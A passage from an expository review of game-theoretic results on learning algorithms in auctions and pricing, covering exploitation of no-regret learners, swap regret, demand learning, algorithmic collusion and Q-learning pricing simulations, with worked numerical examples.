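Pacing can guarantee half of the best liquid welfare while leaving some bidder with high regret, because liquid welfare leaves out most of the loss that regret measures. The advertiser that alternates between $0.30 and $0.64 wins slots worth $47 per 100 auctions instead of $50, but its budget for those auctions is $12.50, so it adds $12.50 to liquid welfare either way. In the market with three pacing equilibria, liquid welfare is $10 per pair of slots in all of them, the most that the two budgets allow, although advertiser 2's profit ranges from $3.33 to $6.40. A platform can therefore guarantee a reasonable total without being able to guarantee that any particular advertiser spends its money well.

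The positive results about individual bidders hold in narrower settings than the theorem. Balseiro and Gur's convergence proof and Afiouni and Kroer's both assume that bidders' spending responds in the right way, and the Bing simulations use data from only one platform. Afiouni and Kroer suggest that close competition may explain why pacing works well in practice, and they expect problems when one advertiser keeps beating much weaker rivals by a wide margin. Platforms can check for this without computing an equilibrium. Yang and colleagues point out that a platform already sees every multiplier its software sets, and that large swings in an advertiser's multiplier suggest the advertiser is losing money it could have kept.

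## Proofs about exploiting a rival that learns

An opponent may know which algorithm a bidder uses and plan against it. Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024) point out in *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* that platforms are well placed to do this, because they often know advertisers' bidding algorithms in detail and may have designed them. Theorists model this as a game between a learner, which runs a known algorithm, and a leader, which plans ahead. They ask how much the leader can gain and which learning algorithms prevent it.

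### The Stackelberg value

The usual benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a leader can earn by committing in advance to a strategy, possibly a random one, when the follower knows that strategy and best responds. It is never less than the leader's payoff in a Nash equilibrium, because the leader could commit to its equilibrium strategy.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild conditions, a leader can earn about its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. The leader plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round, so the learner faces an unchanging environment, and its regret can vanish only if it plays a best response in nearly all rounds. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the leader earns less than its Stackelberg value. That value assumes the learners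 play a Nash equilibrium, but they can coordinate in other ways.

### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

Some learners let the leader earn more. Hartline shows this with a game from Deng and colleagues, in which the leader chooses between Up and Down and the learner has three actions. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the learner's:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
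| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play Down against Right, but a learner that expects Down plays Mid. If the leader commits to playing Up with probability p below 1/2, the learner plays Mid and the leader gets −2. If p is between 1/2 and about 0.91, the learner plays Right and the leader gets 2 − 4p, which is at most 0. Above 0.91, the learner plays Left and the leader gets 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

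Now suppose the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. The leader plays Up for 500 rounds and Down for the next 500:

| After round | Total for Left | Total for Mid | Total for Right | Learner plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | (end) |

From round 551 the leader plays Down against Right and earns 2 per round, or 900 in all. That averages 0.9 per round over the 1,000 rounds, and the average approaches 1 as the 0.1 in the table shrinks. Mid would be the learner's best action throughout the second half, but its total includes 500 losses from the first half and only catches up as the game ends. The leader played differently in the first half, so those losses don't show how well Mid would do now.

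The learner earns 0 in total, and no single action would have earned more, so it has no static regret. Mean-based algorithms such as exponential weights change their action probabilities gradually around each switch, so the leader loses a share of its profit that shrinks to zero over time.

Deng and colleagues also identify cases in which the leader cannot do this. In one, the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount. In another, the learner has only two actions, so low static regret implies low swap regret.

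### Why low swap regret protects the learner

The learner in the example has a swap regret of 450, because Mid would have earned 1 more in each of the 450 rounds in which it played Right. Hartline explains that a swap-regret learner avoids the trap because it tracks payoffs separately for each action it takes. When it switches to Right, it begins a fresh record, in which Mid is ahead from the first round. It soon moves to Mid, and the leader gets −2.

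The general proof runs as follows:

1. Sort the rounds by the action the learner took. Within each group, the leader used its own actions in some proportions.
2. If the learner has low swap regret, its action in each group was close to a best response to those proportions.
3. The leader could therefore have earned about the same average by committing to those proportions, so it earned at most about the Stackelberg value in that group.
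4. The same limit holds for the average over all groups.

The leader's excess over its Stackelberg value is at most the learner's average swap regret multiplied by a constant that depends on the game. Hartline gives a game in which this constant can be as large as one likes, so the leader can earn far more than its Stackelberg value even when the learner's regret is small. If the leader plays Up, it earns 1 when the learner plays Left and 0 when the learner plays Right, while the learner earns 0 from Left and 0.01 from Right. If the leader plays Down, both earn 0. The Stackelberg value is 0. But if the leader plays Up half the time and the learner always plays Left, the leader earns 0.5 per round on average, while the learner loses only 0.005 per round compared with always playing Right.

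*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022), by Mansour and colleagues, proves conversely that for any algorithm without low swap regret, there is some game in which a leader can earn a constant amount per round more than its Stackelberg value. That game may have many actions and be very different from an auction, so an algorithm with high swap regret may still be safe from exploitation in a particular market.

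### A seller facing a learning buyer

The first such result was about auctions. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) consider a seller with one buyer whose value for the item is drawn afresh each round. In their example, the value is $0.25 half the time, $0.50 a quarter of the time and $1 a quarter of the time, for an average of $0.50. A seller that posts one fixed price earns at most $0.25 per round on average, or $300 over 1,200 rounds.

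The seller can do better against a mean-based buyer that runs a separate copy of its algorithm for each value. The seller accepts only two bids, $0 and $1. A $0 bid gets nothing, while a $1 bid gets the item free for the first 600 rounds and for $1 in each of the remaining 600.

| Buyer's value | Profit per free round | Profit per later round | Bids $1 until round |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | $0.25 | −$0.75 | 800 |
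| $0.50 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | 1,200 |
| $1 | $1 | $0 | 1,200 |

Each copy keeps bidding $1 until its losses have used up the profit from the free rounds. The seller collects $1 in every round from 601 to 800 and in half of the last 400 rounds, for a total of $400. It can collect almost the buyer's entire value of $600 by offering more bids, with free and expensive periods that start at different times. The seller does not need to know how the buyer's values are distributed. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several mean-based buyers.

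This auction relies on the buyer bidding more than the item is worth to it, which never helps in ordinary first-price or second-price auctions. If the buyer won't overbid, the seller's best plan is a first-price auction with a reserve price that falls over time. In the example, the seller accepts only bids of $0.50 for the first 400 rounds, then also accepts $0.25, and earns about $350. A buyer with a value of $1 keeps bidding $0.50 until the end, because the $0.25 bid won nothing in the early rounds and its average payoff takes the rest of the game to recover. Depending on the distribution of values, such an auction can earn many times as much as the best fixed price, or only a small fraction of the buyer's value.

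Braverman and colleagues point out that a buyer that keeps overpaying is not necessarily foolish, because it cannot tell whether the expensive rounds are the new norm or a passing anomaly. They also mention anecdotal evidence that search engines change reserve prices when an advertiser is the only bidder, though this evidence does not show that they are exploiting learning software.

### When the learner's value is private

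Having no swap regret does not by itself protect a buyer whose private value changes. In the $400 example, each copy of the buyer's algorithm has zero swap regret. At a value of $0.50, for instance, the buyer always bid $1 and broke even, as it would have by always bidding $0.

The buyer's mistake appears only when its values are considered together. In the last 400 rounds it had already stopped bidding $1 when its value was $0.25, but it still paid $1 when its value was $0.50. Switching from that whole plan to one that bids $1 only when its value is $1 would have saved about $50. A stronger measure, polytope swap regret, counts such gains. Mansour and colleagues proved that keeping this regret low protects a learner in every game with private information. Rubinstein and Zhao (2024), in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, proved that if no value is too rare,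 a learner must also keep it low to be safe in every such game.

Rubinstein and Zhao also study first-price auctions in which the leader is a rival bidder. The leader cannot exploit a mean-based learner whose value is fixed and publicly known, but if the value varies and is private, the leader can exploit the learner by getting it to bid $0.

Suppose a slot is worth $1 to the leader and $2, $4 or $8 to the learner, and ties go to the learner. The learner bids $0 as long as that bid has earned the most on average. If the slot is worth $2 to the learner, $0 can still be its best bid when only half of the leader's bids have been $0 and the rest have been spread up to $1. At $8 the learner loses more by missing a slot, so seven eighths of the leader's bids must have been $0. The leader makes all its $0 bids in roughly the first half of the game and bids higher afterwards. The learner then keeps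 bidding $0 to the end if its value is $2, but stops after about 67% of the rounds at $4 and about 57% at $8.

A leader that commits to one strategy can earn the best profit at essentially only one of these values. The changing plan earns a fixed share of the best profit at every value, so its advantage grows in proportion to the number of values when each is twice the previous one.

### Bidding algorithms that resist exploitation

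A buyer that does not care about profit can easily protect itself from exploitation. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* that a buyer that always bids $0 gives the seller no revenue. The aim is an algorithm that protects the buyer and also has low regret.

Braverman and colleagues built an algorithm that compares the buyer's play at each value with its play at lower values. When the buyer's value is $0.50, it would detect that bidding as it does at $0.25 was more profitable. But when values can fall anywhere in a range, the algorithm's regret grows as T^(7/8), where T is the number of auctions. Over a million auctions, that is about 180,000, compared with 1,000 for algorithms whose regret grows as √T, if the constants are near 1.

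Kumar and colleagues showed that online gradient ascent, a simple and popular method, achieves regret of order √T and also resists exploitation. They describe a buyer's strategy by how often the buyer makes each bid, with higher bids assigned to higher values. After each auction, the algorithm shifts these frequencies slightly in the direction that would have raised its profit. The seller can earn at most what the best fixed price would bring, plus an amount of order √T.

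The algorithm is safe because it keeps no record of past rounds beyond its current bid frequencies. Suppose each free round raises the frequency of a high bid by 0.01 and each expensive round lowers it by 0.01. After 600 free rounds the frequency is at its maximum of 1, and 100 expensive rounds bring it back to 0. A similar algorithm keeps a running total, which would be 6 after the same 600 rounds, so the frequency starts to fall only after 500 expensive rounds. That version is mean-based, and a seller can exploit it.

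Cai and colleagues explain more generally which algorithms are safe. They use linearised regret, which assumes that profit would keep changing at the rate measured at the buyer's current strategy. Suppose that in one auction the buyer wins whenever its value is among its top 60%, the lowest of which is $0.50. Cutting the frequency of all its positive bids by 1% would save it 1% of its payments. It would also lose the least valuable 1% of its wins, worth about $0.50 each, which is 1% of $0.30 per auction. If the seller earns more than $0.30 per auction, the cut is profitable and counts as linearised regret. A fixed price of $0.50 would also earn $0.30, so the seller can beat the best fixed price by at most the buyer's linearised regret against always bidding $0.

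Almost any standard learning algorithm can keep this quantity low if it learns from the linearised payoffs. Exponential weights is exploitable when a buyer runs a separate copy for each value, but safe in this form. Its regret then grows as √(T × ln K), where T is the number of auctions and K the number of possible bids, compared with √(T × K) for gradient ascent. With 100 bids and a million auctions, these are about 2,100 and 10,000. Ordinary low regret does not prevent exploitation. Cai and colleagues construct a buyer that does better than every fixed strategy, while the seller still earns a constant amount more per auction than the best fixed price would bring.

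### Learners and leaders with budgets

A budget changes the benchmark for what a leader can earn against a learner, because switching strategies partway through can earn more than the best single strategy. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions*, by Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, gives a small game in which each player chooses action 1 or 2. If both choose 1, each earns 3 and the leader pays 3 from its budget. If both choose 2, each earns 1 at no cost. Otherwise neither earns anything. With a budget of 0.5 per round, the leader's best single strategy is to choose 2 in every round, which earns 1 per round. But if the leader chooses 1 for the first sixth of the game and 2 afterwards, and the learner follows, the leader uses its whole budget and earns an average of 1.33 per round.

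The leader gains here even if the learner responds instantly, so the three researchers do not count this gain as exploitation. Their benchmark, the budgeted Stackelberg value, lets a leader with one budget split the game into two phases. They prove that in second-price auctions, a pacing rule much like Balseiro and Gur's limits a rival bidder to this value plus an error of order T^(2/3). Each of the learner's values must be either zero or not tiny compared with the rival's. The result extends to first-price auctions if the learner can choose only among pacing multipliers.

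*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) describes a game where each player has three actions and a leader earns 1/2 per round against gradient ascent, more than its Stackelberg value of 1/3. The paper also shows that no deterministic learner is safe in every game, because a leader that can predict each move wins every round of a guessing game. The paper's algorithm forecasts the leader's play, randomizes its response where necessary, and limits the leader's total gain above its Stackelberg value to the order of √T over T rounds in every budgeted game. The algorithm needs to see what each of its actions would have earned and cost.

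### Should users tell their own software the truth?

Most advertisers do not write a bidding algorithm. They tell an automated agent what a click is worth, and this report is a strategic choice too. Kolumbus and Nisan ask whether it pays to be truthful when two users have agents that run exponential weights:

| Auction | Is the true value the best report? |
|---|---|
| One slot, second-price | Not always: exaggerating can pay |
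| Several slots, generalised second-price | Not always: exaggerating can pay |
| One slot, first-price | Yes, apart from a loss that vanishes over time |
| Two slots, generalised first-price | No: one user exaggerates and the other understates |

Suppose a slot sold by second-price auction is worth $0.40 to one user and $0.50 to the other. If both report their true values, the first user always loses. If the first user reports $1 instead, the auction becomes the earlier example, in which the winner pays only about $0.27 on average, so the first user gains about $0.13 per auction. In a first-price auction for one slot, the price settles close to the lower reported value. The reports therefore work like bids in an ordinary second-price auction, and each user does best by reporting its true value.

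Suppose there are two slots, first-price payments and two users whose true values are both 1. The reports settle with one user claiming as much as possible and the other claiming about 0.54. The platform then gets 11% of the total value and the users keep the rest, whereas the platform gets 31% when both users are truthful.

The result for single-slot first-price auctions assumes that the only opponent is another learning agent. If the seller's reserve price falls over time, a buyer using a mean-based agent can again gain by misreporting its value. In the $350 example, a buyer who values the item at $1 but reports $0.50 still gets it every time, and pays $0.33 on average instead of $0.50. With a version of gradient ascent from Kumar and colleagues, a buyer can gain at most on the order of √T by misreporting, whatever the competing bids and reserve prices are.

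## Proofs about sellers who learn prices

Most sellers do not know their demand curve, so many proofs about learning sellers begin with how to estimate one. A seller who estimates the curve needs far fewer experiments, because sales at $1.60 then also give information about sales at $1.55.

### Estimating demand while rivals change prices

Suppose two sellers have no production costs, and each sells

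units per period = 250 − 100 × (own price) + 40 × (rival's price),

give or take some random noise. A seller that knew this formula and expected its rival to charge q would charge (250 + 40q)/200. When both do this, they end up at the competitive price of $1.56, where each earns $244 a period. The monopoly price is $2.08, where each earns $260.

Sellers in these models see every posted price and their own sales, but not their rivals' sales. They cannot run a clean experiment, because the rivals do not hold their prices still in the meantime. Bracale, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Revenue Maximization under Sequential Price Competition*, get around this by having everyone experiment at once. Their sellers do not need to assume that demand is a straight line. Sales depend on a weighted sum of all prices through some increasing curve, and the seller knows neither the weights nor the curve.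 Each seller does the following:

1. For a fixed number of periods, it draws its prices at random.
2. It fits a straight line to the first part of these data, which gives the weights.
3. It uses the weights to turn each period's prices into a single score, and fits an increasing curve of sales against that score to the rest of the data.
4. From then on, it charges whatever would maximise its estimated revenue if its rivals repeated their last prices.

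Step 2 finds the right weights even when demand is curved, as long as the random prices follow a bell-shaped distribution such as the normal. Step 3 is restricted to s-concave curves. When s = 1 the curve is concave in the ordinary sense, when s = 0 its logarithm is concave, and negative values of s allow curves that bend upwards more sharply. With s-concavity, each seller has a single best reply to its rivals' prices.

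Step 4 leads to the competitive price if sellers do not react too strongly to each other. The proof requires that when all rivals raise their prices by $1, a seller's best price always rises by less than $1. In the example, it rises by 20 cents. If both sellers start at $2.08 and know the demand formula, their prices go to $1.67, $1.58, $1.57 and then $1.56.

A longer random phase costs more revenue but leaves smaller estimation errors. A phase of τ periods costs revenue in proportion to τ, and the remaining errors cost up to about τ^(−2/5) per period, or T × τ^(−2/5) over T periods. The two costs are equal when τ is T^(5/7), so regret grows as T^(5/7), and prices approach the competitive level at the rate T^(−1/7). Over a million periods, that means about 19,000 periods of random prices and a remaining price gap of about 0.14, if the constants are near 1. In simulations with two to six sellers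 and up to 3,200 periods, both regret and the price gap shrank faster than the formulas predict.

Real competitors are unlikely to agree on a period of random pricing. Bracale, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Price Competition under Generalized Linear Demands*, give a method that doesn't need one, for sellers who know the shape of their demand curve but not the weights. Each seller adds a margin for uncertainty to the estimated revenue at every price and picks the price with the highest total. Suppose a seller estimates that $1.50 would earn $244, give or take $2, and that $1.90 would earn $233, give or take $15. It tries $1.90, because the total is $248 at that price and $246 at $1.50. The trial narrows the margin, and the seller soon goes back to $1.50 if the estimate was right.

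With N sellers, the regret of this method grows as N² × √T, apart from a logarithmic factor, and no method can improve on its dependence on T. The average squared distance from the competitive price shrinks as N²/√T. This guarantee does not cover the price in the last period, because a seller that seldom departs from its preferred prices learns little about other prices.

Both papers measure a seller's regret against the best reply to its rivals' actual prices in every period. Sellers can keep average regret low against this demanding benchmark because they all use the same method, which makes their prices settle down, so the best reply changes little from one period to the next. Bracale, Banerjee and colleagues defend the assumption that sellers share a method with the example of a pricing service that many independent hotels in Colorado use. They add that prices might rise above the competitive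 level if some sellers switched to another method.

### Sellers who ignore their rivals' prices

Collecting competitors' prices costs money, and many sellers model their sales using only their own price. Some research suggests that this may even raise their profits, because sellers who all ignore each other's prices can drift towards high prices. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) compares these "oblivious" sellers with "informed" ones, who include every competitor's price in their demand model. Both types fit a linear model to past data and charge the price that looks best, with a small random change to keep learning.

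In the example market, the true effect of a seller's own price is −100 units per dollar. An oblivious seller instead estimates

−100 + 40 × r,

where r is how much the rival's price has tended to rise when the seller's own price rose by $1. If both prices have moved together by chance, each seller sees that its price increases cost it few sales and concludes that its customers are loyal. In fact, customers stayed because the rival had become more expensive too.

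| r for both sellers | Estimated effect of own price | Price at which both settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | $1.56 |
| 0.5 | −80 | $1.79 |
| 1 | −60 | $2.08 |

In the last row, two sellers who know nothing about each other charge exactly the monopoly price.

The value of r depends on chance events in each run. Wu and Zeevi simulated this market, in smaller units, with two oblivious sellers whose random price changes faded at the rate that is best for a monopolist. One run ended near the competitive price, one near the monopoly price and one in between. They prove that when the random changes fade, average prices settle at a level that differs from run to run.

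A seller is protected if it varies its price more than its rival does. Suppose A's price typically varies ten times as much as B's, and the two prices have a weak correlation of 0.1. B's price hardly moves when A's does, so r is only 0.01 for A, which estimates the effect of its own price almost correctly. For B, r is 1, because A's price moves so much that even a weak correlation distorts B's estimate. B estimates its own price effect as −60 and ends up charging about $1.97, while A charges $1.65. B earns $234 a period, about $16 less than its best reply would bring, and the loss never shrinks. A earns $271, more than it would at the monopoly price. Wu and Zeevi prove the general result: if one seller's price variation grows faster than everyone else's, its average regret goes to zero, while the others lose a constant amount per period except by coincidence.

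Every oblivious seller therefore has a reason to experiment more than its rivals, and they all end up making random price changes whose typical size never shrinks. Wu and Zeevi call the cost of these changes an "exploration tax". In the example, if each seller adds a random amount of up to 30 cents either way, the variance is 0.03 and the tax is 100 × 0.03 = $3 per period. Average prices then converge to the competitive level, but each seller earns $241 instead of $244, and its profit gain index is about −0.18.

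The convergence proof requires the experiments to be large compared with the influence of rivals' prices. In 18 simulated markets that missed this requirement by a factor of 10 to 100, prices still converged at the predicted rate, so the requirement is much stricter than necessary.

Informed sellers avoid the tax. They can tell the effect of a rival's price from that of their own, so their experiments can fade away, and in a market where everyone is informed, regret grows only about as fast as √T. The table gives a seller's long-run profit gain index, where 0 is the competitive level:

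| | Rival is oblivious | Rival is informed |
|---|---|---|
| Seller is oblivious | below 0 | below 0 |
| Seller is informed | 0 | 0 |

A seller earns more by modelling its rival's prices, whatever the rival does. An informed seller facing an oblivious one still has regret that grows in proportion to time, because it cannot foresee the rival's random price changes. This regret does not lower its average profit below the competitive level.

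The table assumes that oblivious sellers never stop experimenting. When two oblivious sellers in the simulations reduced their experimentation on the same schedule, most runs settled above the competitive price, and both sellers profited from ignoring each other. Wu and Zeevi consider this result fragile, because sellers are unlikely to match schedules without coordinating, and prices returned to the competitive level when the schedules differed. But sellers who buy the same pricing software could have matching schedules without discussing them. Wu and Zeevi also cite 2026 work by Baek, Farias and Wu, in which firms randomise prices for an initial period, fit a monopolist's demand model and then stop experimenting. These firms' prices can also end up above the competitive level.

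### Low static regret permits high prices

Sellers can also skip demand estimation and use a general learning algorithm to choose from a list of prices. Nisan and Zerah ran two such algorithms, exponential weights and follow-the-leader with random head starts, in the logit market with 15 possible prices. In runs of a million periods, both settled at the competitive price.

Low static regret does not explain this result. Nisan and Zerah prove that in a logit market where customers must buy from someone, sellers with no static regret can charge prices as high as they like. For example, in a market with one customer per period on average, no production costs and a competitive price of 2, two sellers have no static regret if both repeatedly charge 10 for 100 periods and then 1,000 for one period.

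| Seller's policy | Earned while the rival charges 10 | Earned when the rival charges 1,000 | Total per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the pattern | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Always charge 8 | 705 | 8 | 713 |
| Always charge 993 | 0 | 992 | 992 |

No constant price earns more than the pattern, so neither seller has static regret, although they earn about ten times the competitive profit. Half of their income comes from the rare period at 1,000, and a seller that always undercut the price of 10 would miss that income. The same construction works for any minimum price if the second price is high enough.

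This is an existence result. The sellers would need algorithms that follow a matching schedule, much like the ones Crippa and colleagues construct. The result also depends on customers being unable to leave the market.

### Learners that avoid dominated prices

Exponential weights would not stay in this cycle, because a price of 8 does better than a price of 10 in 100 of every 101 periods. Nisan and Zerah call an action δ-dominated if some other action has done strictly better in all but a share δ of the rounds so far. They call a learner domination-avoiding if, for every ε above 0, there is a δ above 0 such that in any long enough run the learner plays δ-dominated actions in at most a share ε of the rounds, whatever its rivals do.

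This condition is weaker than being mean-based, because the learner has to drop only the actions that have done worse almost every time.

When both sellers in the logit market learn this way, they discard prices in stages. Suppose they can charge anything from 1.00 to 1.93, in very fine steps. The best price against a rival at 1.93 is 1.66, and it is lower against any cheaper rival. In every round, 1.66 therefore earns more than any higher price, and both sellers stop using the higher ones. Once neither charges more than 1.66, the same reasoning rules out everything above 1.55. Low prices disappear in the same way, because 1.32 earns more than any lower price even against a rival that charges 1.00.

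| Stage | Lowest remaining price | Highest remaining price |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.66 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.49 |

The range narrows toward the competitive price of 1.47. With a coarser list of prices, the process may stop early, but Nisan and Zerah prove that only prices within two grid steps of the competitive price can remain. If sellers price in steps of 0.05, they end up between 1.37 and 1.57 in nearly all rounds. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, and its version for the logit market covers two sellers with identical costs and quality. The theorem rests on a more general result that in any finite game, domination-avoiding learners almost never play an action that this kind of repeated elimination removes.

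Nisan and Zerah show that the definition covers many familiar methods:

- fictitious play, which always plays the best reply to the rivals' past mix of actions
- all mean-based learners, including exponential weights with a fixed learning rate and Exp3, if they restart on a schedule of ever longer blocks
- exponential weights with a learning rate that declines over time, which is not mean-based
- every algorithm with low swap regret, since playing an action that nearly always does worse than another builds up swap regret
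- any of these methods when the seller runs a separate copy for each of a limited number of situations, such as each pair of prices in the last period

The last item means that remembering the rival's last price is not enough to keep prices high. Q-learning, which often ends up with high prices in simulations, also keeps separate records for each pair of past prices, but it falls outside the definition because it maximises today's profit plus the future profit it expects after setting today's price. In the logit market, a Q-learner at the monopoly price may find that cuts are followed by periods of low prices, and so leave its price alone. A domination-avoiding learner has to cut, because 1.66 has beaten 1.93 in every round so far. Nisan and Zerah regard the exclusion of sufficiently far-sighted algorithms as the main limit of their result.

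### High prices without threats

The elimination argument works only if both sellers avoid dominated prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) study what happens when only one seller is a well-behaved learner. In their simplest market, total demand is fixed, production costs nothing, the cheaper seller gets every customer, and no price can exceed 1. The monopoly price is therefore 1, and the competitive price is close to 0.

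The first seller, the learner, sets prices with a no-regret algorithm. The second draws its price from the same distribution in every period, whatever the learner does. It can choose the distribution so that its price exceeds x with probability 0.37/x, for every x between 0.37 and 1. The learner then earns 0.37 on average at any price x in this range, because it makes the sale with probability 0.37/x. A tiny adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice, and the learner settles there. The second seller charges about 1 in 37% of periods, and the learner makes the sale. In the other periods the second seller undercuts the learner, and its earnings averaged over all periods are also about 0.37. Customers pay 0.74 on average, or about 74% of the monopoly price.

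The second seller does not need a policy this sophisticated. If it picked prices uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the learner's best price would be 0.50, and customers would pay 0.375 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that against any no-regret learner, every policy that earns the second seller at least as much as random pricing gives both sellers a fixed share of the monopoly profit. They prove the same for a logit market. The proven shares are small, and the figure of 0.74 comes from their numerical work. Both models assume that buyers never leave the market, which makes high prices easier to sustain.

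If the first seller's algorithm also has low swap regret, the pair of strategies can be a Nash equilibrium in the choice of algorithms. The first seller is already playing a best reply to the second seller's fixed price distribution, so no other algorithm would earn it more. The second seller cannot gain by reacting to the first, because a leader can earn at most its Stackelberg value against a low-swap-regret learner, which the fixed distribution already earns.

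The second seller has high regret. The learner nearly always charges just under 1, so in hindsight a constant price slightly below that would have earned almost 1 per period instead of 0.37. But the regret calculation leaves out that the learner would have undercut this constant price.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices converge to the competitive level when both sellers use mean-based algorithms in the winner-takes-all market. Low prices therefore depend on both sellers' algorithms, so a regulator that approved only one seller's software would not know what prices to expect.

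### A no-regret seller in a colluding market

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) starts with a market in which N sellers use AI agents that already keep the price high, at 1, by threatening to punish anyone who undercuts. One seller then replaces its agent with a no-regret strategy, which represents a person who sets prices by hand.

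If the agents punish undercutting by charging 0 forever, the newcomer soon triggers the punishment and the price collapses. But a milder threat also deters the agents from undercutting. With ten sellers sharing the market, each earns 0.10, so a threat to charge 0.10 forever is enough. The newcomer then learns to charge just under 0.10, and that becomes the market price.

Other threats can leave the price higher, but there is a limit. With ten sellers who earn 0.10 each, the argument runs as follows:

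1. Since the agents were in equilibrium, no seller can earn more than 0.10 by switching strategy, and that includes switching to a no-regret one.
2. Since the newcomer has no regret, no constant price would have earned it more than 0.10 either. A constant price just under 0.50 would have won whenever all the others charged 0.50 or more, so they can have done so in at most 20% of periods. In the same way, they can all have charged 0.20 or more in at most half of the periods.
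3. Adding up these limits for every price level gives an average market price of at most 0.33.

For N sellers with equal profits, the limit is (ln N + 1)/N, which is 0.85 for two sellers and 0.06 for a hundred. The same limit holds up to a constant factor if the seller that switches earned no more than the median. If M sellers switch, the price is at most M/e^(M−1), whatever the remaining sellers do. This bound is 0.74 when two sellers switch and 0.09 when five do.

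The effect of no-regret learning on prices depends on which seller adopts it. Collina and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which one seller charges slightly less than 1 and takes every sale, while threats from the others keep everyone else at 1. If the seller with all the profit becomes a no-regret learner, the price stays near 1. They suggest that regulators may gain more from requiring low regret of the less profitable sellers.

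The result also assumes that the remaining agents stick to their original strategies. If they notice the newcomer and settle on a new equilibrium in response, the price can stay close to 1 however many sellers there are, because the agents no longer need to hold down the profit of a seller that has already left the arrangement. This exception may matter more as pricing agents get better at recognising their competitors. The model also assumes that people behave as no-regret learners, which the proofs cannot test.

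### Whether this is collusion

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues quote Joseph Harrington's definition of collusion, the usual one in economics. It requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes firms want to keep prices above the competitive level. High prices from any other cause count as a failure to maximise profit. Courts in the United States instead look for an agreement between the firms.

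Wu and Zeevi apply the economists' distinction to oblivious sellers and describe their high prices as failures to learn. This fits because each of those sellers could earn more by modelling its rival. The seller that never reacts is harder to classify because it makes no threats, yet the high prices it and the learner charge are not a mistake, since neither could earn more with a different algorithm. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to cover strategies without threats.

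Hartline disagrees. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), he argues that collusion requires two parties who could each refuse to take part. The learner in this example is competing as well as it can against a rival whose prices are high anyway, and it has no better way to refuse. On this view, "collusion" describes threats that sellers make to each other and prearranged patterns that either seller could leave, such as the cycle of 10 and 1,000. Customers pay too much in all of these cases, so "supracompetitive" is the safer term when only the prices are known.

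The choice of word affects what regulators could ban. Hartline would allow only pricing algorithms with low swap regret. Sellers could demonstrate that theirs qualify without revealing their code. If every seller complied, prices would be competitive. The rule would ban both the rival that never reacts and sellers that are merely bad at setting prices. "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb," Aaron Roth, one of Arunachaleswaran's co-authors, told Quanta Magazine, adding that this has not historically been illegal. Hartline accepts that his rule would not prevent every bad outcome when low-swap-regret algorithms compete with people.

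## Simulations of trial-and-error learners

Nisan and Zerah's proof that learners abandon high prices does not cover Q-learning. No general theorem predicts what several Q-learners will do together, because each one's best price keeps changing while the others learn. Researchers therefore let Q-learners compete in simulated markets and record the prices. Much of the concern about pricing algorithms goes back to one such experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020).

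### How a Q-learning seller sets its price

The experiment uses the two-seller logit market, with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. Each seller chooses among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97 and remembers only the two prices from the previous period. That pair of prices is the "state", so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible states. The seller keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each price, or 3,375 entries. Each entry is the seller's estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that state. Profit one period later counts for 95% as much as profit today.

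After each period, the seller updates only the entry it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × [ profit this period + δ × (highest estimate in the next state) ]

Here α is the learning rate, 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ is the discount factor, 0.95. Suppose both sellers charged 1.93 last period, and one now tries 1.66, for which its current estimate is 650. The seller earns 41.2 this period. Its highest estimate in the new state is only 600, because low prices followed on earlier visits to that state. The estimate for 1.66 becomes 0.85 × 650 + 0.15 × (41.2 + 0.95 × 600), or about 644. It falls even though the price cut earned more than the 33.7 from staying at 1.93. If the seller expects to earn 33.7 every period by staying, its estimate for 1.93 is 674, so it goes back to that price.

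The seller sometimes picks a price at random, because always picking the price with the highest estimate would leave most of its table untested. The chance of a random pick after t periods is e^(−βt). In the main experiment β is 0.000004, so the chance is 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. Random picks alone update each table entry about 20 times.

In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, two sellers know nothing about demand and cannot communicate. A run stops when neither seller's preferred price has changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 periods. This takes 850,000 periods on average in the middle of the range of settings tested, and from 400,000 to several million across the range.

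### High prices and a forced price cut

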